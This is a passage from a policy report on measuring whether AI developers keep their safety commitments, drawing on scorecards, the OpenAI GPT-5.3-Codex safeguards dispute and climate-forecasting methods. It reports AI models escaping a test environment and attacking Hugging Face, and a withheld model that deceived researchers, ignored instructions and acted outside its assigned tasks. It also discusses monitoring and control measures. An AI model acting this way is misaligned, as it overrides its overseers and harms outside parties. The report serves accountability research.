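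Some zeros are stronger evidence of a breach than others. The companies promised to publish reports on their models, so if a careful search finds no report, the company has probably broken its promise. Two of OpenAI's five zeros were of this kind. They were for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses, though the researchers' criteria may have been stricter than the promise. Zeros for rewarding people who report flaws are similar evidence, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on both indicators for these schemes.

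An assessor could narrow the range by counting such zeros as failures and leaving the rest as unknown. Counting only the 21 zeros for reward schemes as failures would lower the maximum for all the commitments from 100% to about 96%. Narrowing the range much further would require companies to disclose more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. Companies could then publish a report on each commitment six months after signing.

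Another option is to ask the companies directly. Wang and colleagues describe how MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information. Replies can reveal things a search would miss, but they are self-reported.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute takes a different approach in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a survey, and five returned it. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best. They graded against fixed standards but chose their own weights. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

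| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
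| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

By a rough count, 19 of the 37 indicators measure what companies do or how their models behave. They cover testing, performance on safety benchmarks, responses to incidents, monitoring of internal use, safety research and the treatment of whistleblowers. Another eight concern written policies and company structure. The remaining ten, on sharing information, include both conduct, such as publishing the standing instructions given to a model, and further promises, such as signing the European Union's Code of Practice.

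Grading conduct separately from policy can change how a company looks. Meta's written policy scored higher than its record, with a C− for its safety framework but a D+ for its risk assessments and a D− for current harms.

For most of the conduct indicators, the reviewers compare a company's conduct with their own standards rather than with its promises. In the formula, this is closer to R − A than to P − A. A developer that promised thorough testing and skipped it could get the same grade as one that promised nothing. The whistleblowing indicators come closer to measuring an implementation gap, since they cover both a company's policy and its record. Reviewers found the two inconsistent at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba.

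The index also contains evidence of a clear breach. By signing the Seoul commitments, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) promised to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit. Neither had done so by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months later. This case is unusually easy to judge because outsiders can check whether a document has been published without access to the company.

No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the reviewers assessed. These trials compare how well people complete a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost no company had obtained a fully independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished some of their work after its staff had already been using the model widely for some time. Checking only whether testing preceded public release would have missed this delay.

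### Open-weight models and the choice of reviewers

The index suits companies that sell access to a model better than those that publish its weights, as Mistral often does. Mistral could fairly object that some indicators measure things an open-weight developer cannot control. One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model.

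Losing control of published weights is also a reason for concern, because the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model after people have copied it. But publishing weights does not explain all of Mistral's poor grades. A company that publishes weights can still test its models first, write a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, and Mistral got an F in all three of the areas that cover these. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also publish weights, and both scored higher.

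A broader criticism is that several reviewers share the institute's concern about catastrophic risk. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Some indicators also reward that concern by giving companies credit if their leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks, or if they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that thinks these risks are exaggerated will lose marks for its opinion.

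The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. It chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and gave them common grading scales. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the most worried reviewers graded more harshly.

The reviewers' views probably affect the grades most in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Without this area, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9 and Mistral's to 0.4 at most, but the top four would stay in the same order and Mistral would still be last. The reviewers' views may have affected their other grades too.

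### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Averages and grades can hide how hard it is to judge a single case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, is the safety report for a new coding model, the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. That threshold is for models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI was not sure that the model had reached it, but could not rule it out.

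If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company, among other things, to have safeguards against misalignment before using the model widely internally. These safeguards are meant to contain a model that works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its promise, because California's SB 53 had come into force in January. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

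The first disagreement was over what the framework requires. In its table of thresholds, the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment as a requirement, with no further condition. The risk column states that a model could escape OpenAI's controls if it had strong cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had meant long-range autonomy to be a condition for the safeguards too, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

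The critics' reading fits the text better. The same column limits other safeguards to models released outside the company, so the framework's writers knew how to add a condition when they wanted one. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and the LessWrong post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) also called it unambiguous.

Even so, the ambiguity predates this release, so OpenAI did not invent it as an excuse. Ten months earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" required for High cyber capability and found the role of autonomy unclear. A second table in the framework also gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it links long-range autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards.

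If OpenAI's reading is right, the next question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson said that the model did not show such autonomy on these tests and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less capable model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. US government testers had also seen GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress after tens of hours of work.

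OpenAI used opposite standards of proof in the same report. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because OpenAI could not rule this out, but that it lacked long-range autonomy because OpenAI had no good evidence of this. The first standard is the cautious one, and the framework does not specify which standard applies to autonomy.

The safeguards themselves were less disputed. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and could not stop harm as it happened. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. So if the requirement applied, OpenAI probably did not meet it.

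| What triggers the safeguards | Who has to prove what about autonomy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability alone | Nobody, since autonomy is irrelevant | Breach |
| High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | OpenAI must rule autonomy out | Breach |
| High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | Critics must show that the model has it | No breach |

Two of the three combinations lead to a breach, but an assessor shouldn't read this as a two-in-three chance, because the result depends on how a court or regulator would interpret the clause. None had publicly done so as of February, and the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A gap report would have to record the case as disputed and publish its reasoning. It could also give the implementation gap with and without the alleged breach.

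Much of the critics' evidence came from OpenAI, which had disclosed the High rating, its lack of a robust autonomy test and the weakness of its monitoring. The LessWrong post points out that enforcing the law here would punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. A company with a vaguer framework and a shorter system card would have been much harder to accuse. The post also says fines in the millions would probably not delay a release by even a day.

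### What happened after the dispute

OpenAI faced the same question again in March, when it released a general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

In July, two more OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which weakened the argument about autonomy for these newer models, but the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

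The attack also started a similar argument about a higher threshold, "Critical" cyber capability, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached it. One part of the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the models had probably qualified, but accepted that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the rating.

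The attack did not trigger SB 53, which applies only to certain kinds of incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California sued over the attack in November 2026.

OpenAI's monitoring improved. On 18 August, the company disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had access to tools. Its new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed alignment testing and close monitoring as the company's protections for internal use.

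OpenAI adopted much stronger monitoring about six months after the first complaint. A yearly gap report would count this as an improvement in A, but that improvement would not show whether the company broke its promise in February.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI has also held back a model for safety reasons. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because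 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

OpenAI gave up a major product in a competitive market only weeks after launching the previous version, which is good evidence that internal safety tests can change what the company does. The decision was consistent with its August announcement that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour from its models.

It is harder to say which commitment OpenAI kept, because the framework does not set a pass mark for honesty or obedience. Outsiders don't know what standard OpenAI applied, how far the model fell short of it, or how comfortably GPT-6 Astra had met it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An assessor would need all three models' results on the same tests to know whether OpenAI had improved the model or relaxed the standard.

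A developer that keeps a model off the market can still use it internally. Some of OpenAI's promises, including the one at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, concern internal use, so an assessor should not count withholding a model as keeping those promises.

Decisions not to release a model also bias the evidence. Anyone can check a released model's system card for broken promises, while outsiders may never learn that a quietly dropped model existed. Public records could therefore understate how often companies act cautiously. But companies also have a reason to publicise their restraint and keep quiet about their lapses, which would bias the record in the other direction. Without a full list of release decisions, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

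### Other trackers and missing system cards

Several other projects compare AI developers. The Future of Life Institute listed these in July 2026:

| Project | What it compares | Latest update listed |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ratings | The text of safety frameworks | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims | Companies' work to prevent catastrophic risks | September 2025 |
| OECD report on the G7 reporting scheme | What companies voluntarily told the G7 about managing risk | September 2025 |
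| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What developers disclose about their models | May 2024 |

Zach Stein-Perlman created both AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. By July 2026, neither had changed for about ten months, and Anthropic had replaced its entire framework in that time. The old scores are still useful as history, but a reader could easily mistake them for a description of current practice.

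The Midas Project investigates individual cases and raises them as they occur, which can uncover details that a yearly score would miss. But investigators tend to look for suspicious cases, so the number they find doesn't measure how often companies comply.

Evidence about system cards is even more scattered. xAI's Grok 4 had no card, and *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think V2 in February 2026 with no discussion of safety. Nobody appears to keep a full record of when each model and its system card came out, although anyone could compile one from public dates.

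Such a record would also need to describe what each card contains. OpenAI published a 33-page card for GPT-5.3-Codex with the model, a delay of zero days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day with a 212-page card and about 50 more pages on the risk of sabotage. Length is a crude measure, and OpenAI's model was more specialised, but an assessor who counted only days would treat the two companies as equal.

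### What remains unmeasured

The largest omission in this evidence is whether developers follow their safety frameworks. None of these projects checks a developer's conduct against each clause of its current framework. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence about six weeks before the Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks. SaferAI scores what developers promise in their frameworks, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute mostly apply their own standards when grading conduct.

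Weight security is almost as hard to assess. It was the companies' weakest area in the White House study, but the Future of Life Institute does not grade it directly because companies disclose so little. The two main studies of conduct therefore provide the least evidence on the main protection against model theft.

No one has counted how often companies have had to act on their safety commitments. Suppose one developer's models cross ten capability thresholds in a year and it applies the right safeguards nine times, while another's cross one and it complies. The first has a compliance rate of 90% and the second 100%, but the second has been tested only once. Public evidence tends to include the one failure and omit most of the nine successes, so outsiders can't use it to calculate even the first developer's rate.

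A company may keep a commitment by doing what it would have done anyway. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to do even without the commitment. To estimate a commitment's effect, researchers would need to compare each company's conduct before and after it signed, and preferably also compare it with the conduct of similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues measured conduct only after the companies had signed, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the commitments improved safety.

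## Projecting what developers will do

UNEP projects emissions years ahead, which gives governments time to act, whereas existing AI scorecards assess what developers have already done. An AI report could also include a current-practice projection, an estimate of what a developer will do by a given date if its present conduct continues. This would be much like UNEP's current-policies scenario.

### Building a projection

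An assessor could build a projection in four steps:

1. List the developer's commitments and what triggers each one, such as a model crossing a capability threshold.
2. Estimate when each trigger is likely to occur, and so the chance that it will occur in the coming year.
3. Estimate the chance that the safeguard will not be ready when the commitment requires it.
4. Multiply the two chances, weight the result by the commitment's importance, and add up the results.

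As a formula:

expected shortfall = Σ (w × p × q)

Here w is the weight, p is the chance of the trigger, and q is the chance that the safeguard is not ready if the trigger occurs. For a commitment without a trigger, such as publishing a report every six months, p is 1.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary developer. All the numbers are invented, and each commitment has a weight of 1.

| Commitment | p | q | p × q |
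|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous biology requests if a model could help novices make a weapon | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Protect the weights against well-funded hackers if a model could carry out major cyberattacks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Monitor all internal use if a model could automate AI research | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Total | | | 0.52 |

At this rate, the developer would fall short about once every two years. If the chance of a model that can automate AI research doubled to 0.4, the total would rise to 0.66, even if the company were just as careful as before. The effect is large because monitoring is the safeguard least likely to be ready.

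The total of 0.52 is the expected number of shortfalls, not the probability of at least one. If the three shortfalls were independent, that probability would be 1 − (0.82 × 0.80 × 0.86), or about 44%. They probably aren't independent, since one unexpectedly strong model could set off all three triggers. Depending on how closely they are linked, the probability could be anywhere from 20% to 52%, but the expected number stays the same.

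A developer that promises nothing has an expected shortfall of zero. To avoid rewarding this, the assessor should repeat the calculation for every safeguard that the required level includes. Suppose this adds two safeguards the developer never promised, each with a p of 0.5 and a q of 0.8. They contribute another 0.80, for a total of 1.32. The projected implementation gap is 0.52 and the ambition gap is 0.80.

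q depends largely on when the trigger occurs and when the safeguard is finished. If a trigger is certain to occur within the next 12 months, is equally likely in any month, and the safeguard will be finished in six months, q is 0.5. If the work slips by three months, q rises to 0.75, and the expected time without the safeguard more than doubles, from 1.5 months to about 3.4. The assessor should report this time as well, because a one-day lapse and a six-month lapse count the same in a simple count.

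A developer can keep a safety promise even if the safeguard is late. If it has promised to have a filter before release and the filter is three months late, it can delay the model's release by the same amount.

### Forecasting the triggers

An assessor could estimate p using test results from successive models, published forecasts of AI progress and any forecasts the developer shares. Competitor clauses also require a forecast of what rivals will do.

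Recent forecasts of AI progress have needed large corrections. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, reported that AI's ability to program on its own had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. One of its forecasters had assumed that before AI could automate coding, it would have to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. He cut the three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

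An earlier correction was in the opposite direction. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* acknowledges a mistake that an outside critic found in a forecasting model. Fixing it would have moved the median date for a "superhuman coder" back by about nine months.

Predicted dates can also depend heavily on a single assumption. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by assuming that AI will be slow to learn which research results have real value, because that value is hard to measure. With this change, the predicted date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

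Developers can also misjudge the pace of progress. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra reached that level before the update.

Most of these examples are revisions to forecasts whose dates have not yet arrived, so they show that the forecasts are unstable but don't show how accurate they are. It should be easier to predict whether a developer's next model will cross a particular threshold, since the developer has already tested the previous one. Even so, an error of nine months would matter in a one-year projection. Suppose the best guess for the imaginary developer's cyber trigger is 12 months from now, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of nine months. The chance of the trigger within a year is then 50%. If the best guess moves nine months later, the chance falls to 16% and the expected shortfall is 0.38. If it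 moves nine months earlier, the chance rises to 84% and the expected shortfall is 0.66.

### Discounting promises by credibility

To estimate q, an assessor could use the developer's past compliance rate, its progress towards published deadlines and the number of people working on the safeguard. Climate researchers have a more systematic way to judge whether a government will keep a promise.

In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (Science, 2023), Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues rated countries' net-zero targets on whether they were legally binding, whether there was a credible plan for meeting them, and whether current policies already put emissions on a downward path over the next decade. The European Union's target met all three criteria and received a "higher confidence" rating. Others received "lower" or "much lower" confidence ratings.

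The researchers then projected warming under five assumptions about which promises governments would keep:

| Promises that governments keep | Median projected warming |
|---|---|
| None (current policies only) | 2.6°C |
| Higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| Higher- and lower-confidence net-zero targets | 2.0°C |
| All net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all NDCs | 1.7°C |

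(The first two figures are for 2100, while the last is the peak this century.)

About 90% of the targets received a lower or much lower confidence rating. The largest step in the table, 0.4°C, comes from the lower-confidence group. Future warming therefore depends heavily on promises that are doubtful but might still be kept, which are also the hardest to forecast.

Other analysts use different criteria to decide which pledges to count. Imperial College London's *Pledges and policies* (2025) counts a net-zero pledge as credible if the country has a published plan and its policies put emissions on a clear downward path by 2030, whether or not the pledge is legally binding. Climate Action Tracker's (2025) main pledge scenario includes only long-term targets that are binding and that governments have formally submitted, while its optimistic scenario includes every announced target.

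The same three questions would work for AI. An assessor could ask whether a law requires the developer to keep the promise, whether the developer has published a plan with deadlines, and whether it has started the work. A promise in a safety framework covered by California's SB 53 would pass the legal test but could still fail the other two.

The assessor could then calculate the shortfall under several levels of trust, as Rogelj and colleagues did for warming. If the imaginary developer never had a safeguard ready, its expected shortfall would be 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6. Trusting only its biology filter would reduce this to 0.7, and trusting its weight security too would reduce it to 0.2. The assessor can calculate this range without putting a precise probability on each promise. To arrive at 0.52, the assessor has to assume that a doubtful promise fails, say, 40% of the time, and nobody has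 the data to support such a figure for AI. An early report should publish the range alongside its central estimate.

A low rating does not mean that a developer should have promised less. Rogelj and colleagues point out that targets naturally come before the measures to meet them, and that promising something already certain to happen adds no ambition.

### What happened to companies' 2020 climate targets

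Since AI developers have a short record, an assessor might start from how often companies keep other voluntary promises. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that expired in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) missed them. The targets of the other 320 (31%) had "disappeared", meaning that the companies had not disclosed the outcome by 2021.

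Some companies had replaced the missing targets with more ambitious ones for later years. Others may have quietly dropped theirs after realising they would fail. The researchers used the companies' own data to calculate the outcomes of the missing targets for absolute emissions, and found that 63% would have failed.

Among companies with a known outcome, 12% missed their targets. If 63% of all the disappeared targets were also missed, the failure rate for the whole sample would be about 28%. An assessor who used only reported outcomes could therefore set q much too low.

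Companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, but only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure. News media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them. On average, missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, although announcing a target had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings. An assessor should be wary of assuming that fear of embarrassment will make AI developers keep their promises.

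Stricter rules may not prevent targets from disappearing. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of the targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it, though reports of success may also be less reliable in countries without such rules. SB 53 could give AI developers a similar incentive to weaken a framework before a deadline.

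Many current climate targets also look doubtful. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026), a report for the business research group The Conference Board, found that 58% of S&P 500 companies with targets for their direct emissions had reported flat or rising emissions since 2021. Some may still meet their targets, but investors can see the problem years before the targets are due. A current-practice projection would give similar warning about AI commitments.

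These failure rates are only a rough guide to AI. Companies measure emissions by common accounting standards and had years to meet their 2020 targets, whereas AI commitments are often vaguer and can come due when the next model is released. An assessor should replace the climate figures with AI figures as the record of AI outcomes grows.

### Anthropic's training delay

Forecasters have already projected the effect of one safety measure, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November 2026. The delay moved the pretraining of the company's next model from November to January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling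 the delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. Forecasters can use the model to compare when a capability would arrive with and without a given measure. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low.

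The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed only pretraining. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the January run will benefit from what they learn. The main loss is six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days would set progress back by about 2.5 days.

Forecasters have used related methods to estimate the effect of stronger measures. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such waits in the same model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates the effect of a 15% cap on computing power for research that makes AI more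 capable.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
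| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to each new model. In estimating the effect of the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement, so a rule with exceptions would have less effect.

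These estimates are rough. Lifland's figures and those of Gould and Bostock come from the same model, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. Lifland also wants a much broader pause, and a low estimate helps his case. But the reason for the small effect, that delaying one training run does not stop other research, is convincing whatever his views.

The estimate also leaves out the purpose of the delay. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, which would reduce q in the formula. Suppose the chance that the new model's protections would not be ready was 0.6 in November and will be 0.3 in January. The delay would then halve the expected shortfall, even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A gap report should show both effects, because a measure can make one company much better prepared without giving the rest of the world much more time.

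### How far ahead to project

A power plant that opens today may run for decades, so climate modellers can predict much of the emissions in 2035 from equipment that already exists. But an AI developer can replace a model within weeks and rewrite its policy in a day. A one-year projection for OpenAI published in June 2026 would have been out of date by September, because by then OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and the company had paused some training, rated a model Critical for the first time and started rewriting its framework.

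Climate policy can also change quickly, as it did in the United States in 2025, but existing power plants and cars limit how fast emissions respond. By contrast, when a developer removes a filter, the change may affect every user of the model the same day.

Some parts of AI safety change slowly. Protecting model weights against a well-funded government can require new buildings, hardware and staff, so an assessor could reasonably project it a year or two ahead. Three to six months is more realistic for filters and release decisions. The publisher should update the projection every quarter, and again whenever a developer changes its framework or one of its models crosses a threshold.

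"Present conduct" also needs a definition. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and ten days later it was running again. A projection based on one day's conduct could have assumed a long pause or none, depending on the day. The assessor could instead use conduct over the past year and add any changes the developer has announced by a fixed cut-off date, much as UNEP did for US policy reversals in 2025.

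### Scoring the projections

Forecasts are easy to reinterpret after the event, so the publisher should fix the details in advance. Each forecast needs a precise question, a deadline, a probability and a source that will determine the answer. For example, anyone can check the dates to answer "Will the developer publish a system card within 14 days of every model release before 30 June?" A question such as "Will its security be adequate?" works only if the publisher defines "adequate" and has access to the evidence.

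The publisher should also keep an unedited copy of its method. If it improves the method, it should run the old version alongside the new one for at least a year.

Once the outcomes are known, the publisher can calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (f − o)² / n

Here f is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

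Suppose the imaginary developer's models cross the biology and cyber thresholds but not the one for automating AI research. The trigger forecasts were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so their score is (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.10. The publisher can score the q forecasts only for the two triggers that occurred. If the biology filter was ready and the weight security was not, their score is (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20.

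Three forecasts are far too few to judge a method. With nine developers and ten commitments each, the publisher would have 90 forecasts a year, although one industry-wide surprise could affect many of them at once. The publisher could also check calibration, such as whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

When an event is rare, a forecaster can score well without skill. If 5% of safeguards are late, a forecaster who gives every safeguard a 5% chance of being late scores 0.0475, which looks excellent but does not identify any risky developers. The publisher should therefore compare its score with the score from repeating last year's average. If its forecasts scored 0.040 against a baseline of 0.0475, they would be about 16% better.

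Withdrawn commitments need a separate category, since nearly a third of the 2020 climate targets disappeared. The forecaster could give a probability to each of "kept", "missed" and "withdrawn", then add the three squared errors to get a score from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). If a developer withdraws a commitment, a forecast of 60% kept, 20% missed and 20% withdrawn would score 1.04. A forecast of 90%, 5% and 5% would score about 1.72 because it nearly ruled out withdrawal.

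The publisher would still have to decide when a revised promise counts as withdrawn. Jones distinguishes three kinds of revision: technical recalibrations that keep a target as ambitious as before, changes to its deadline or level, and outright retreats. The publisher could score a promise under a new test if the AI developer replaced an obsolete test with an equally demanding one. If the developer moves the deadline or lowers the standard, the publisher should record the original promise as withdrawn and make a new forecast for the revised one.

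## The data developers would have to disclose

Scoring a forecast requires finding out what happened. This is usually possible for emissions because governments have to report them and outsiders can check the reports. AI developers decide how much to reveal about most of their safety work, so an AI gap report would need new disclosures and someone to verify them.

### How governments and researchers check climate data

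No government can measure every chimney and exhaust pipe in its country. It calculates most emissions instead:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Burning a tonne of typical hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country that burns 100 million tonnes a year reports about 0.24 Gt from coal. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, governments use methods from the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, and enter the results in common tables. Developing countries that lack the capacity can leave out some details. A government that improves its method also recalculates earlier years, so that the change in method is not mistaken for a change in emissions.

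As a cross-check, the methods have a government add up the fuel that power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burned, then calculate the total again from national supply (production plus imports, minus exports and additions to stocks). If the two results differ by more than about 5%, the government should look for a mistake. International experts then review the report, question the government and list improvements. They cannot punish anyone and are not allowed to judge whether a country's pledge is ambitious enough.

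Researchers can also make their own estimates. The International Energy Agency and EDGAR, a European Commission database, use statistics on fuel, industry and farming. When the United States missed the April 2025 deadline for its annual inventory, researchers could still estimate its emissions this way. But these estimates are only partly independent, because governments supply many of the statistics. In 2015, China revised its figures to show it had burned up to 17% more coal a year than it had reported, so outside estimates based on the old figures had been too low.

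Physical measurements can reveal errors that everyone's statistics share. In 2018, Alvarez and colleagues estimated from measurements at oil and gas sites, checked against aircraft data, that the US industry leaked about 60% more methane than the official inventory showed. Satellites now find large methane leaks at individual sites. They are less useful for carbon dioxide, because the air already contains so much that new emissions barely stand out.

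### What outsiders can check about AI

Researchers can test a released model without the developer's help. They can send it dangerous requests, count how many it refuses and compare the result with the system card. They can also record when the developer published the model, its system card and each version of its safety framework.

Even tests by outsiders have limits. The developer can change its filters the day after a test, or suspend the tester's account. A tester who gets a dangerous answer can't tell whether the company would have noticed later and banned a real attacker. Outsiders also rarely get to test the model without its filters, which is the version someone would have if they stole it.

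Four parts of a developer's work are mostly out of reach:

- **Internal use.** Staff may use a model for months before its release, or use one that the company never releases.
- **Security.** A theft of model weights might never become public, and a long period without a known theft may only mean that nobody noticed one.
- **Staffing.** Job advertisements and online profiles give a rough headcount but don't show what people work on.
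- **Unreleased models.** Outsiders cannot test them and may not know that they exist.

Computing power is only partly visible from outside a company. Satellite images and planning documents show how large a data centre is and roughly how much electricity it can use, which gives an idea of its total computing power. They do not show how the company divides that power between safety research and everything else. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year project on controlling AI more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the project's team never received anything close to this, but no public data could confirm or refute the report.

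Outsiders affected by an incident sometimes learn about it before the developer does. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. A disclosure rule therefore depends on how well companies monitor for incidents, because they cannot report what they haven't noticed.

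### What a gap report would need

The table lists the data each developer would have to disclose. "Major model" here means any model more capable than the developer's previous ones, released or not.

| Data | Unit | How often | Who sees it | Gap it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Start and end dates, model version | Every major model | Public | Implementation |
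| First internal use and public release | Dates | Every major model | Release: public. Internal use: regulator at once, public after six months | Implementation |
| Capability thresholds | Crossed, not crossed or not ruled out, with the date of the judgement | Every major model, and when the judgement changes | Public | Implementation |
| Safeguard coverage | % of requests and % of products | Quarterly | Public | Ambition and implementation |
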